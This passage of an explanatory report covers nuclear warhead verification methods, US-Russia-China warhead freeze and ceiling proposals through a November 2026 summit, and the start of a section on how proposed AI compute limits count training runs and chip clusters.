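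2. In private, the owner preloads sets of detectors with the negative of the warhead's image. Where the warhead blocks many neutrons, the owner puts in many bubbles beforehand.
3. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which sets to use on the other objects.
4. The owner exposes each object to the beam while both sides monitor the beam's strength.
5. Both sides count the bubbles.
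6. The inspector picks some detectors, which the owner resets and exposes again to prove that they work.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles per detector. A detector behind a thick part of the warhead gains 300 bubbles during the exposure, so the owner preloads it with 700. Another detector, behind a thinner part, gains 600, so the owner preloads it with 400. Both detectors end at about 1,000, as they would with no object in the beam, so the inspector sees only a flat image with random noise. If someone has removed plutonium from the thick part and 450 bubbles form there instead of 300, the total is 1,150. That excess of 150 is nearly five times the normal random variation of about 32, so the inspector would notice it.

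The owner could also fake the preload to match a fake warhead, so the inspector chooses which detectors go with which object. With one reference and one fake, there is a 50% chance that the fake preload is used with the genuine warhead and produces a visible error. In slides for a talk, Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), which reported the first laboratory test, also gives the odds for larger groups. Suppose there are ten objects, nine of them fakes, and a mismatched object has a 10% chance of passing anyway. The owner escapes detection if the single genuine preload is matched with the single genuine warhead, which has a 10% chance, or if the mismatched objects pass. The total chance of escaping is at most 0.1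 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. If the rounds are independent, a second one reduces it to less than 4%.

The test used aluminium and steel cubes instead of nuclear material, with seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles. The table shows how often random noise alone would produce a deviation as large as the one measured:

| Object compared with the reference | Chance from noise alone |
|---|---|
| Identical cubes | 47% |
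| Same cubes, left and right swapped | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The last case matters most, because a careful cheat would make a small change. If the two sides had agreed to reject an object only when the chance was below 1%, this fake would have passed. Philippe and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or repeated tests for such cases. They say the method still needs to be tested with more bubbles, other neutron energies and real nuclear material.

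### Weaknesses of the method

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the method and pointed out that it proves only that the objects are alike. If the reference is an empty container, every other empty container will match it.

Inspectors could take the reference warhead from a deployed missile on a surprise visit. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), this warhead is almost certainly real, because a country's deterrent depends on its missiles carrying real warheads. Inspectors would then have to guard the reference for as long as they needed it. The method also works only for types of warhead that are on missiles. Russia's largest group of stored warheads is nonstrategic, and Russia doesn't mount these on missiles or aircraft in peacetime, so there is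 no obvious place to find a trustworthy reference for them.

A failed test can also reveal secrets. If a genuine warhead sits slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges appear in the image. If the neutron beam fails completely, the inspector sees the whole preload, which is the negative of the warhead's image. Very small errors could add up over many inspections. Marleau and colleagues also note that cryptographers can repeat a computer test thousands of times, while a single radiation measurement could take tens of minutes to hours.

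Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried another approach, which identifies materials by how their atomic nuclei react to radiation. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek and colleagues (2017) tested a version that combines the warhead's signal with that of a foil. The foil contains the same isotopes in amounts the inspector doesn't know, so the combined signal conceals the warhead's composition. The inspector compares this signal with the one from a reference warhead and the same foil. The team could distinguish stand-ins for real and fake warheads in a realistic time. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) later showed that a version using neutrons was feasible.

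These results suggest that the identity problem can be solved, at least for warheads that can be compared with a reliable reference. But the tests were done in laboratories on cubes or stand-ins, and much work remains before both militaries would allow such equipment near a real warhead.

### Warheads that nobody declared

Random sampling is an efficient way to check a list of declared warheads. Suppose a country declares 4,000 stored warheads and the exact position of each, but 200 of the containers (5%) hold dummies and the real warheads are somewhere else. If inspectors choose 60 containers at random and can reliably identify a warhead, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one dummy. With only 40 dummies (1%), the chance falls to about 45%, and inspectors would have to open about 300 containers to get back to 95%.

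But it can't show that the list is complete:

| What the country has | False entries in the list | Chance that 60 checks find a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 declared warheads, all genuine | 0 | 0% |
| 3,800 genuine warheads and 200 dummies at declared positions | 200 | 95% |
| 4,000 declared warheads, all genuine, and 500 more in a secret bunker | 0 | 0% |

Inspectors get the same results from the honest country in the first row and the cheating country in the last. Opening all 4,000 containers wouldn't expose the cheating, because every entry in the list is true. A better detector wouldn't expose it either, because inspectors wouldn't take it to the secret bunker.

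To check for undeclared warheads, inspectors need the right to visit sites the country has not declared. Podvig writes that confirming complete disarmament would require opening virtually any facility to inspection on request. Even then, inspectors would need some idea of where to look, probably from satellites, spies or defectors.

A hidden stock carries risks for its owner, as Nitze argued about hidden SS-20s. Working warheads need fresh tritium, and each delivery could expose the stock. But a country could store the warheads without tritium and add it only when it decided to use them, so the need for tritium isn't a reliable safeguard.

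Intelligence estimates are a weak check on whether a country has declared all its warheads. For several years, the low and high American estimates of Russia's nonstrategic warheads differed by 1,000, so Russia could have left several hundred out of a declaration without contradicting them. The United States had also missed the SS-23 missiles that Moscow left out of its INF declaration, even though missiles are much larger than warheads and therefore easier to detect.

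Confirming that no warheads are hidden matters much more for deep cuts than for a cap near present levels. If each side may deploy 1,550 warheads, 100 hidden ones would add about 6% to one side's force, and only if it had missiles or bombers to carry them. If a future treaty cut each side to 100 warheads, the same hidden stock would double one side's force.

### Access to storage sites

Knowing a storage site's layout, alarms and guard routines would help anyone planning to attack it or steal a weapon. Podvig notes that intruders have breached the security of some sites. NATO and the United States have never officially disclosed where American nuclear bombs are kept in Europe, although outsiders have identified the six bases.

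Inspectors could also see weapons that their treaty doesn't cover. Russia's Kolosovka site can store warheads for all the nuclear-capable forces in the Kaliningrad region, including aircraft, ships and ground-launched missiles. If a treaty covered only one of these groups, its inspectors might still see warheads for the others. Russia had concerns about intrusion in 2020, when it rejected the verification measures that Washington proposed for a freeze on all warheads.

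The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of more than 25 states, has worked on these problems since 2014, developing procedures and equipment. France and Germany hosted exercises at a research centre in Jülich in 2019 and 2022 in which inspectors followed a mock warhead through dismantlement. The exercises tested whether inspectors could keep track of one declared object, which is much easier than finding undeclared ones.

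### The Menzingen exercise

Podvig and his colleagues at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tried a simpler task on 8 March 2023, staging an inspection to confirm that a site held no nuclear weapons. The site was a former Swiss air defence base near Menzingen, about 600 by 400 metres, with 32 hardened bunkers. In the scenario, the parties to a treaty had promised to remove all nuclear weapons from storage near their military bases.

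Six people played inspectors and six played hosts. The inspectors gave two days' notice but named the site only on the morning of the visit, about 90 minutes before they arrived. They found several structures missing from the hosts' diagram. Some were harmless, such as a barbecue area, but one was a bunker identical to those that could have held weapons. The hosts, following their script, said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it, so the inspectors could only measure its door and photograph it with an instant camera. Podvig concluded that inspectors should be able to enter every building inside the fence, with any sensitive equipment covered.

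The inspectors then measured radiation in four bunkers without knowing which contained a source. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues also discuss these measurements in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*.

| Contents of container | Measured | Counts | Alarm level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californium source | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 | Correct alarm |
| Empty | Neutrons | 45 | 28 | False alarm |
| Depleted uranium | Gamma rays, uranium range | 1,744 | 52 | Correct alarm |
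| Empty | Gamma rays, plutonium range | 130 | 146 | Correctly cleared, but close |

The inspectors set the neutron alarm level by measuring the natural background and adding a margin for random variation. With 13 background counts, the level was 13 + 4√13, rounded up to 28. The false alarm probably came from neutrons leaking out of the bunker next door, which held the californium. After the organisers removed the californium, the inspectors measured again and found only 1.5 counts.

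Both errors at the empty containers came from poor background measurements. The inspectors couldn't move the containers, so they measured the neutron background outside the bunker and the gamma background with the detector facing another way. A dishonest host could hide a radiation source nearby during the background measurement, which would make the alarm level too high, and a container with a real warhead could then pass as empty.

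The organisers also used commercial satellites to watch the site before the inspectors arrived. In a real inspection, the hosts could have 24 to 48 hours between receiving the first notice and learning which site would be inspected, and they could use that time to move weapons out. Clouds prevented clear photographs in the last days before the visit, and only two of the six companies approached could supply suitable images. One radar image showed what may have been a moving vehicle. The images would not have proved that nothing left, but a country planning to remove dozens of warheads couldn't have known which satellites were imaging the site.

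The exercise showed that ordinary inspectors with fairly simple equipment can check an empty site. But it was a friendly test with sources that were easy to detect, and one of the two empty containers still caused a false alarm. In a real dispute, a false alarm could lead one government to accuse the other of cheating.

### Whether partial methods are enough

Supporters of warhead verification reply that a treaty doesn't need to solve every problem at once. One partial method is an encrypted declaration. The owner lists every warhead, adds a random number to each entry, converts each entry into a code that nobody can turn back into the original, and gives the codes to the other side. Inspectors later choose a few codes, and the owner reveals the matching entries. The inspectors then check that each entry produces the same code and that the warhead is where the entry says.

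This lets inspectors check 60 entries out of 4,000 without learning where the other 3,940 warheads are, and the owner can't change the list later without being detected. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working prototype that adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let a country show that it complies with a limit without revealing the whole list. The prototype has run only in simulations. It can't detect a warhead that was never on the list, but if one were found, it would be clear evidence of a violation.

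Tags and seals would reduce the number of measurements. Once inspectors have authenticated a warhead, they can attach a unique tag to its container and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. On later visits, they only have to read the tag and check the seal. But technicians regularly take warheads apart for tests and replace parts such as tritium bottles, so inspectors would need an agreed way to follow each warhead through maintenance, or they would have to authenticate it again afterwards.

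Another option is to monitor the whole site instead of each warhead. Podvig suggests securing the fence around a central store, having the owner declare how much plutonium and uranium is inside, and accounting for the material as workers dismantle the weapons. Inspectors wouldn't need to know the number or types of warheads inside. This avoids most of the identity problem, but inspectors have to trust the owner's figures until dismantlement is finished.

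Podvig prefers to start by verifying that weapons are absent, as at Menzingen. Russia and the United States would move their nonstrategic weapons to central stores and open the emptied sites near bases to inspection. The central store associated with Kolosovka is more than 1,000 km away, so a convoy averaging 40 km an hour would need at least 25 hours to bring the warheads back, which would give the other side a good chance of noticing.

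This seems the most practical of the partial methods, because it needs no secret data about warheads and inspectors already know where most of the sites are. But it doesn't limit the size of the reserve. It extends the older treaties' approach of restricting where weapons are, so a country could comply while building more warheads for its central stores.

### Technical obstacles and political refusal

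Plans for monitoring without inspectors mostly don't cover warheads. The Federation of American Scientists considers inspections in Russia, China or the United States implausible in the near future. It supports what it calls "Cooperative Technical Means", in which countries would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track heavy bombers. This could help restore limits like New START's ceiling on launchers, but it wouldn't show how many warheads were on the missiles or in storage.

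A government could also try to prove its own compliance without a treaty. Patton and Podvig proposed this in a 2025 UNIDIR report, which *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* summarises. The state would publish a detailed procedure, rely on open data and possibly invite independent observers. This could convincingly show that a particular bunker was empty, but not that the state had no other bunkers.

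Better technology would help with some of the four problems more than others. More research could produce a reliable way to identify warheads, and letting inspectors move the containers would easily fix the fault in Menzingen's background measurements. Access depends mainly on what governments will permit. Completeness is partly a technical problem, since better satellites and records make warheads harder to hide. But it also depends on access to undeclared places, and some uncertainty would remain even with full cooperation.

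According to Podvig, on-site inspections rarely catch violations directly, and a government's refusal to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of cheating. That is a good reason to value even incomplete inspections. But refusal is ambiguous evidence when a site contains real secrets, because the United States and Russia would both have reasons to keep a bunker closed even if they were complying.

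Political refusal has been the more immediate obstacle in recent years. Russia stopped accepting New START inspections in 2022, although the procedures had been in use for more than a decade and needed no new technology. The Federation of American Scientists reports funding cuts at the State Department, NNSA's nonproliferation office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which leave the United States less able to carry out a new agreement even if both governments wanted one.

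## Proposals to cap all nuclear warheads, stored ones included

Washington and Moscow have discussed including stored warheads in an agreement several times since 1997 but have never agreed on a limit. They came closest in October 2020, when both governments accepted a one-year freeze on all warheads in principle but could not agree on how to verify it.

### The Helsinki framework of 1997

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki in March 1997 on the outline of a START III treaty. According to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), each side would cut its strategic warheads to between 2,000 and 2,500 by the end of 2007. The two countries would also exchange information about their strategic warhead inventories and destroy some of the warheads. These measures were meant to make deep cuts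 irreversible and to prevent "a rapid increase in the number of warheads", which uploading would allow.

The joint statement does not specify whether stored warheads would count toward the ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500. A White House fact sheet, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, compared the ceiling with the deployed warheads that START I and START II allowed, and the Arms Control Association described it in 1997 as a limit on deployed warheads. So the Helsinki proposal would probably have limited only deployed warheads, with separate rules for the reserve. The presidents did not decide how many warheads each side would have to destroy or how the other side would confirm the destruction.

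They were more cautious about nonstrategic warheads. Their experts would "explore, as separate issues" possible measures for tactical weapons and for long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, including ways to build confidence and share information.

The framework stalled because the presidents had agreed to start negotiating START III only once START II entered into force, and START II never did. According to an account published by the Acronym Institute, Washington was still working out what to propose on inventories and destruction while it waited for Russia to ratify START II. These measures, the hardest part of START III, therefore never reached formal negotiation. When Russia asked for warhead destruction again in 2002, the Bush administration refused because it wanted to keep the warheads it removed.

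### The Senate's condition on tactical weapons

New START left out stored and nonstrategic warheads, and the Senate objected mainly to the second omission. The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (22 December 2010) required the president to certify that the United States would seek talks with Russia on nonstrategic weapons within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The talks were to address the disparity between the two countries' stockpiles and to secure and reduce the weapons "in a verifiable manner". The president also had to explain the lack of an agreement in a yearly report until one was reached.

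The condition covered only the category in which Russia was ahead. It did not mention America's stored strategic warheads, the obvious thing to offer in exchange. The president also had to certify that it was American policy to keep missile defences, one of Russia's main concerns, out of the talks.

The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on nonstrategic weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). American officials also considered a single agreement covering every type of warhead. This would have given Russia a limit on the American reserve in return, but it would probably have needed intrusive verification.

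### The warhead freeze of October 2020

By the summer of 2020, New START was months from expiring, and the first Trump administration was using a possible extension to seek a wider agreement. It first insisted that China join the talks immediately, but dropped that demand after Beijing refused. In August it asked Russia for a political framework covering all warheads, with verification, in return for considering a short extension.

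On 2 October Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, met Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, in Geneva. O'Brien later claimed that Russia had seemed willing to accept an extension and a freeze together. But on 16 October Vladimir Putin proposed extending New START "unconditionally for at least a year" and did not specifically mention a freeze on all warheads. O'Brien called this a "non-starter". Four days later the Russian foreign ministry offered both a one-year extension and a one-year freeze. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election*, could not establish whether Russia had agreed to this in Geneva or changed its position between the two statements.

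The table sets out what each side had proposed and accepted by the end of October:

| Term | American position | Russian position |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Extend for one year | Accepted, after earlier asking for five years |
| Number of warheads | Freeze for one year, covering all ranges, deployed and stored | Accepted as a political commitment |
| Declaration | Each side states its total | Refused as an additional demand |
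| Monitoring | Agree now to technical talks on stationing monitors outside warhead plants later | Refused; left to future negotiations |
| Next step | A formal treaty that includes China | Bilateral talks on everything that affects strategic stability |

Russia accepted a freeze but rejected the checks that Washington attached to it, so accounts that say it rejected the freeze are too simple. Interfax's *Russia agrees to mutually freeze number of nuclear warheads with U.S.* quotes the foreign ministry as saying the offer held "only and exclusively" if the United States added no further demands. Isachenkov and Lee (2020) reported for the Associated Press that the State Department welcomed the offer the same day but described a different deal, saying it was ready to complete "a verifiable agreement".

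Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that Moscow had made two concessions and that Washington should drop its monitoring demand in return. He accused the Americans of wanting "verification for the verification's sake". *New START Deal to Wait for Biden* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov referred to the American inspectors who were stationed outside Russian plants in the 1990s and ruled out a return to that system.

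Monitors at a plant's gate could have helped check a freeze without knowing how many warheads existed. A warhead that arrives for repair and leaves again does not change the size of the stockpile, but if more warheads leave than arrive, the stockpile may be growing. The monitors could not have detected warheads that the owner left out of its declaration or built at a secret plant.

Stephen Biegun, the deputy secretary of state, said in November that the two sides also disagreed about how to define a warhead. Neither government published its preferred definition. The choice matters because a definition could include or exclude retired warheads. As of January 2026, the United States had an estimated 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and another 1,342 that were retired but intact. If a freeze covered all 5,042, the United States could dismantle 100 retired warheads and build 100 new ones, increasing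 its usable force without changing the total. If the freeze covered only the 3,700, returning retired warheads to service would break it. But inspectors would have to distinguish retired warheads from stored ones of the same type, and the only difference might be in the owner's records.

Russia's offer would have committed each government to freeze its warhead total without requiring either to declare it. Washington was right that nobody could have verified this. But the freeze was to last only a year, and the United States could hardly have built enough warheads in that time to matter. Reif and Bugos point out that the two countries had accepted political commitments without strict verification before. An unverified freeze would probably have been more valuable as a precedent than as a limit. Marshall Billingslea, the American negotiator, still treated Russia's agreement in principle as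 a precedent, saying it "now sets the floor" for future talks.

Trump then lost the election, and on 10 November Ryabkov said he saw no basis for a deal. Joe Biden extended New START for five years soon after taking office, which gave Russia the extension it had originally wanted without any freeze.

In a Strategic Stability Dialogue that began in 2021, Biden's officials argued for including all Russian nuclear weapons in a future agreement. Russia wanted to discuss nonnuclear weapons, missile defence and outer space as well. The two sides held three meetings before the United States broke off the dialogue over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

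### A single ceiling with a free choice of mix

Outside government, Steven Pifer and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution in Washington developed a detailed alternative. Pifer and O’Hanlon, in *Nuclear Arms Control Opportunities*, urged Barack Obama to take up arms control again after his re-election in 2012. Their idea was to put almost every warhead under one number and let each country decide how many of each kind to keep. Several versions exist:

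| Proposal | Ceiling for each country | Limit within the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pifer and O'Hanlon | 2,000–2,500 warheads of all kinds, except retired ones | 1,000 deployed strategic warheads |
| *Strengthen US Security Through Nuclear Arms Reductions* | 2,500 warheads of all kinds | 1,000 deployed strategic warheads |
| *Smaller and Safer* | 1,000 strategic and tactical warheads together | Free choice of mix |

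In a memo for Obama's second term, Pifer wrote that a single limit on all warheads except retired ones, which he left for a separate arrangement, would let the United States trade its lead in stored strategic warheads for a cut in Russia's lead in nonstrategic ones. The smaller limit on deployed strategic warheads, which also appears in Brookings' *Strengthen US Security Through Nuclear Arms Reductions*, keeps the part of New START relevant to surprise attack. *Smaller and Safer*, a 2010 Foreign Affairs article, explains that letting each side choose its own mix of warheads might appeal to Moscow because tactical weapons are a sensitive subject there, mainly due to China's stronger conventional forces.

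Critics thought the plan would leave the United States without enough of a hedge. *Some Bombs Can Be Tossed*, in The National Interest, replies that deploying 1,000 strategic warheads would still leave room for 1,000 to 1,500 others, and that most American missiles would have empty places for them. That answers the critics, but it also means the ceiling would preserve considerable upload capacity.

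The three invented outcomes below illustrate how a ceiling of 2,500 warheads, with no more than 1,000 deployed strategic warheads, would affect the forces that the Federation of American Scientists estimated for January 2026.

| Warheads | US now | US under the ceiling | Russia now | Russia, if it favours nonstrategic warheads | Russia, if it favours a strategic reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
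| Deployed strategic | 1,670 | 1,000 | 1,796 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stored strategic | 1,830 | 1,300 | 810 | 0 | 800 |
| Nonstrategic | 200 | 200 | 1,794 | 1,500 | 700 |
| Total | 3,700 | 2,500 | 4,400 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The United States would retire 1,200 warheads and Russia 1,900, because Russia starts with 700 more. When the two countries' totals and deployed forces are equal, Russia's lead in nonstrategic warheads equals the U.S. lead in stored strategic warheads. Each lead would be 1,300 if Russia kept 1,500 nonstrategic warheads, and 500 if it kept only 700.

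Letting each side choose its mix of strategic and nonstrategic warheads does not guarantee the result the Senate wanted. Russia could comply by scrapping 1,606 strategic warheads and only 294 nonstrategic ones, which would hardly change the situation in Europe. But Russia would then have no reserve strategic warheads to deploy, while the United States could in principle go from 1,000 deployed strategic warheads to 2,300. That would give Moscow a strong reason to keep a strategic reserve and give up more nonstrategic weapons instead. Whether it would do so depends on whether it fears the American reserve more than it values its own nonstrategic weapons, which nobody outside the Russian government knows.

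If a cap left out retired warheads, the United States could meet its ceiling as soon as it retired 1,200 warheads, before dismantling any of them. Its queue for dismantlement would grow to 2,542 warheads, which would take about 37 years to clear at the 2023 rate of 69 a year. In the meantime, a country could return some of its retired warheads to service, as Britain may be doing. A total cap would therefore need a dismantlement schedule to keep retired warheads from becoming a new uncounted stock.

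Verification is the greatest difficulty. Pifer himself said in an interview for Brookings' *Disarming the World* that part of the problem was "what can you actually verify?" The earlier gap of 1,000 between the low and high American estimates of Russia's nonstrategic warheads would be 40% of a 2,500-warhead ceiling.

### Carnegie's smaller steps

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, a Carnegie Endowment report, proposed nine measures that governments could adopt one at a time or as a package. For stored warheads, they suggested that the United States and Russia show each other that certain storage sites are empty, which they called "first steps on a tough problem". United Nations researchers later tested this kind of inspection at Menzingen.

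The proposal would give both militaries practice with inspections at warhead bunkers, which no treaty has allowed, but it would not cap anything. The report also proposed exchanging data on missiles that no treaty counted, and measures to build confidence about missile defences in Europe. The missile defence measures dealt with a Russian complaint, which the Senate had tried to keep out of any talks on tactical weapons.

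In *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, Pavel Devyatkin (2026) argued for keeping New START's limits and leaving tactical weapons to separate negotiations because they are harder to verify. The National Academy of Sciences committee had given similar advice in 1997. The argument for this order is speed, but almost three decades of postponement have not led to the second negotiation, and each side gives up bargaining material if it settles the deployed forces first.

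### Russian objections

Russia has mostly objected that a count of nuclear warheads leaves out other things that could weaken its deterrent, most importantly missile defence. In May 2026 Putin and Xi Jinping declared that Trump's plan for interceptors on the ground and in space threatened strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026).

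A lower ceiling strengthens this concern. If an American defence could stop 200 warheads, that would be about 11% of the 1,796 strategic warheads Russia deploys now, but 20% of the 1,000 it could deploy under the Brookings plan. A total cap would also limit stored warheads, which are Russia's quickest means of overwhelming a defence that works better than expected.

Russia makes a similar argument about accurate long-range conventional weapons, which might destroy some of its missiles without using any counted warheads. It also wants Britain and France in any talks. Both are American allies, and a US-Russian ceiling would leave their warheads uncounted. Putin cited their weapons when he suspended New START in 2023.

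These are reasonable military concerns, but Moscow can also use them to avoid discussing its nonstrategic weapons, by asking for things Washington has refused to give. The Senate's 2010 resolution makes it harder for Washington to offer them in a trade. It declared that further limits on American missile defences were not in the national interest, and that adding any limits on long-range conventional weapons to New START would need the Senate's consent. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present.

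Dmitry Medvedev, who signed New START, said in January 2026 that arms control also required a "basic normalization" of relations, and that having no treaty was better than having one that only masked distrust.

### Chinese objections

China's main objection is that its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have over 5,000, including retired ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, was asked whether China would join talks if the other two agreed to reduce their arsenals. He replied that it was "a big 'if'".

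The disparity makes it hard to find a number that all three countries could accept. A common ceiling of 2,500 would allow China to quadruple its arsenal, while a freeze at present levels would leave the American stockpile six times as large as China's. A ceiling on deployed warheads would hardly affect China, because it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. To limit China's current arsenal, Washington needs a count that includes stored warheads.

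American comparisons with China often mix counts of deployed warheads with counts of total stockpiles. Schneider, the former Pentagon official who supported Trump's rejection of New START's limits, cites a Pentagon projection that China would reach near parity with the United States at 1,500 warheads by 2035. That projection covers China's whole arsenal, but 1,500 is close to the number of strategic warheads the United States deploys. The total American stockpile is more than twice as large.

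### American sceptics

Schneider also makes the American case against new limits. He cites the bipartisan Strategic Posture Commission's finding that Russia has broken or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement of the past 20 years, and he argues that Russia would cheat again. He quotes Senator Christopher Bond, vice chairman of the intelligence committee in 2010, who believed that the United States could not reliably verify even New START's limit on deployed warheads. A limit on stored warheads would be even harder to verify.

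Some of his claims go beyond the evidence. For example, he suggests that Russia's strategic forces could have as many as 2,000 more warheads than the Federation of American Scientists estimates, but U.S. Strategic Command's March 2026 figure contradicts this. His general point about verification does not depend on that claim.

The sceptics also want more weapons. Schneider endorses a Heritage Foundation proposal for about 4,625 operationally deployed American warheads by 2050 and thinks the country may need close to that many already. That is more than the present stockpile, so no cap like the Brookings proposal could satisfy him, even with perfect inspections. In 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission took the more moderate position that the government should settle its strategy and force needs before working out what limits to propose. It also called for research on verification.

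### From New START's expiry to Shenzhen

When New START expired in February 2026, the second Trump administration called for talks on a new agreement that would include China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in July that "true arms control" had to involve the United States, Russia and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In the meantime, the administration proposed smaller steps to the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty, such as notice of missile launches and better communication in a crisis. By May the five had not agreed on them.

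Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of its kind. Höller (2026) reports in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* that Trump's officials had surprised many observers by pushing to discuss nuclear reductions there. The three presidents met for 80 minutes, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

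They set no limits on deployed or stored warheads and no timetable for the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they announced no plans for arms control talks, and that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000. That cut would leave about 1,700 warheads in the U.S. stockpile, nearly three times as many as China has. Trump said that a country needed only about ten, but that such reductions were "a hard thing to do for me".

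The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi, in his statement before the meeting, did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. This may mean China has become more flexible, but leaving a sentence out of a summit statement is weak evidence of a new policy.

In December Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote that the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. He also wanted Washington and Moscow to resume talks on a successor to New START. The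 freeze could begin without agreement on a common ceiling, but the promise not to add warheads would leave the American and Russian reserves in storage, and without inspections neither country could be sure that the other was keeping that promise.

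## What proposed limits on AI computing would count

A limit on AI computing, like one on weapons, needs a unit to count. An AI chip is a processor designed for the multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which draws about 700 watts and can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Developers train large models on clusters, which are groups of chips joined by fast connections to share one job. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An idle chip is one its owner is not running, whether it is in a box, installed without power or switched off.

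A rule can count the operations in a training run, the chips in a cluster, or all chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement, uses all three units. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans.

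### Rules triggered by a training run

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. All three laws place duties on developers of models above these thresholds but do not ban the models.

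Such rules do not count idle chips. A company with 100,000 H100s in a warehouse has a count of zero, and so does a company that uses that many only to forecast the weather. This makes sense if the danger comes from the trained model, and it avoids burdening chip owners who don't train large models.

But the count can rise quickly once training starts. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit precision and chips running at half their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in under 12 days. The AI Act gives developers up to two weeks to notify the European Commission after they cross the threshold or learn that they will. A regulator who watches only training totals might therefore hear about a run after it has finished.

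A fixed threshold also covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ in two years, well below the European threshold.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international bans. Four would prohibit training a model with more than a set amount of computation, but their limits ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The other four focused on verification and did not specify a limit.

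### Rules on clusters

A rule on clusters applies to chips that can work together, so it can take effect before training starts. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set thresholds for processing speed. The conversions to H100s in this table assume 16-bit precision:

| Proposal | Licence required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s |
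| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |

A limit in FLOP/s can refer to the maximum speed of a group of chips or to the speed at which they are actually running. Idle chips count only under the first meaning, so a treaty would have to state which one applies.

The MIRI draft uses the first meaning. It adds up the rated capacity of the chips and applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more than 16 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.) A cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory rule is meant to stop people from spreading a training run across many slower chips with large memories.

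Chips are part of the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- Their owner has networked them to work on the same job.

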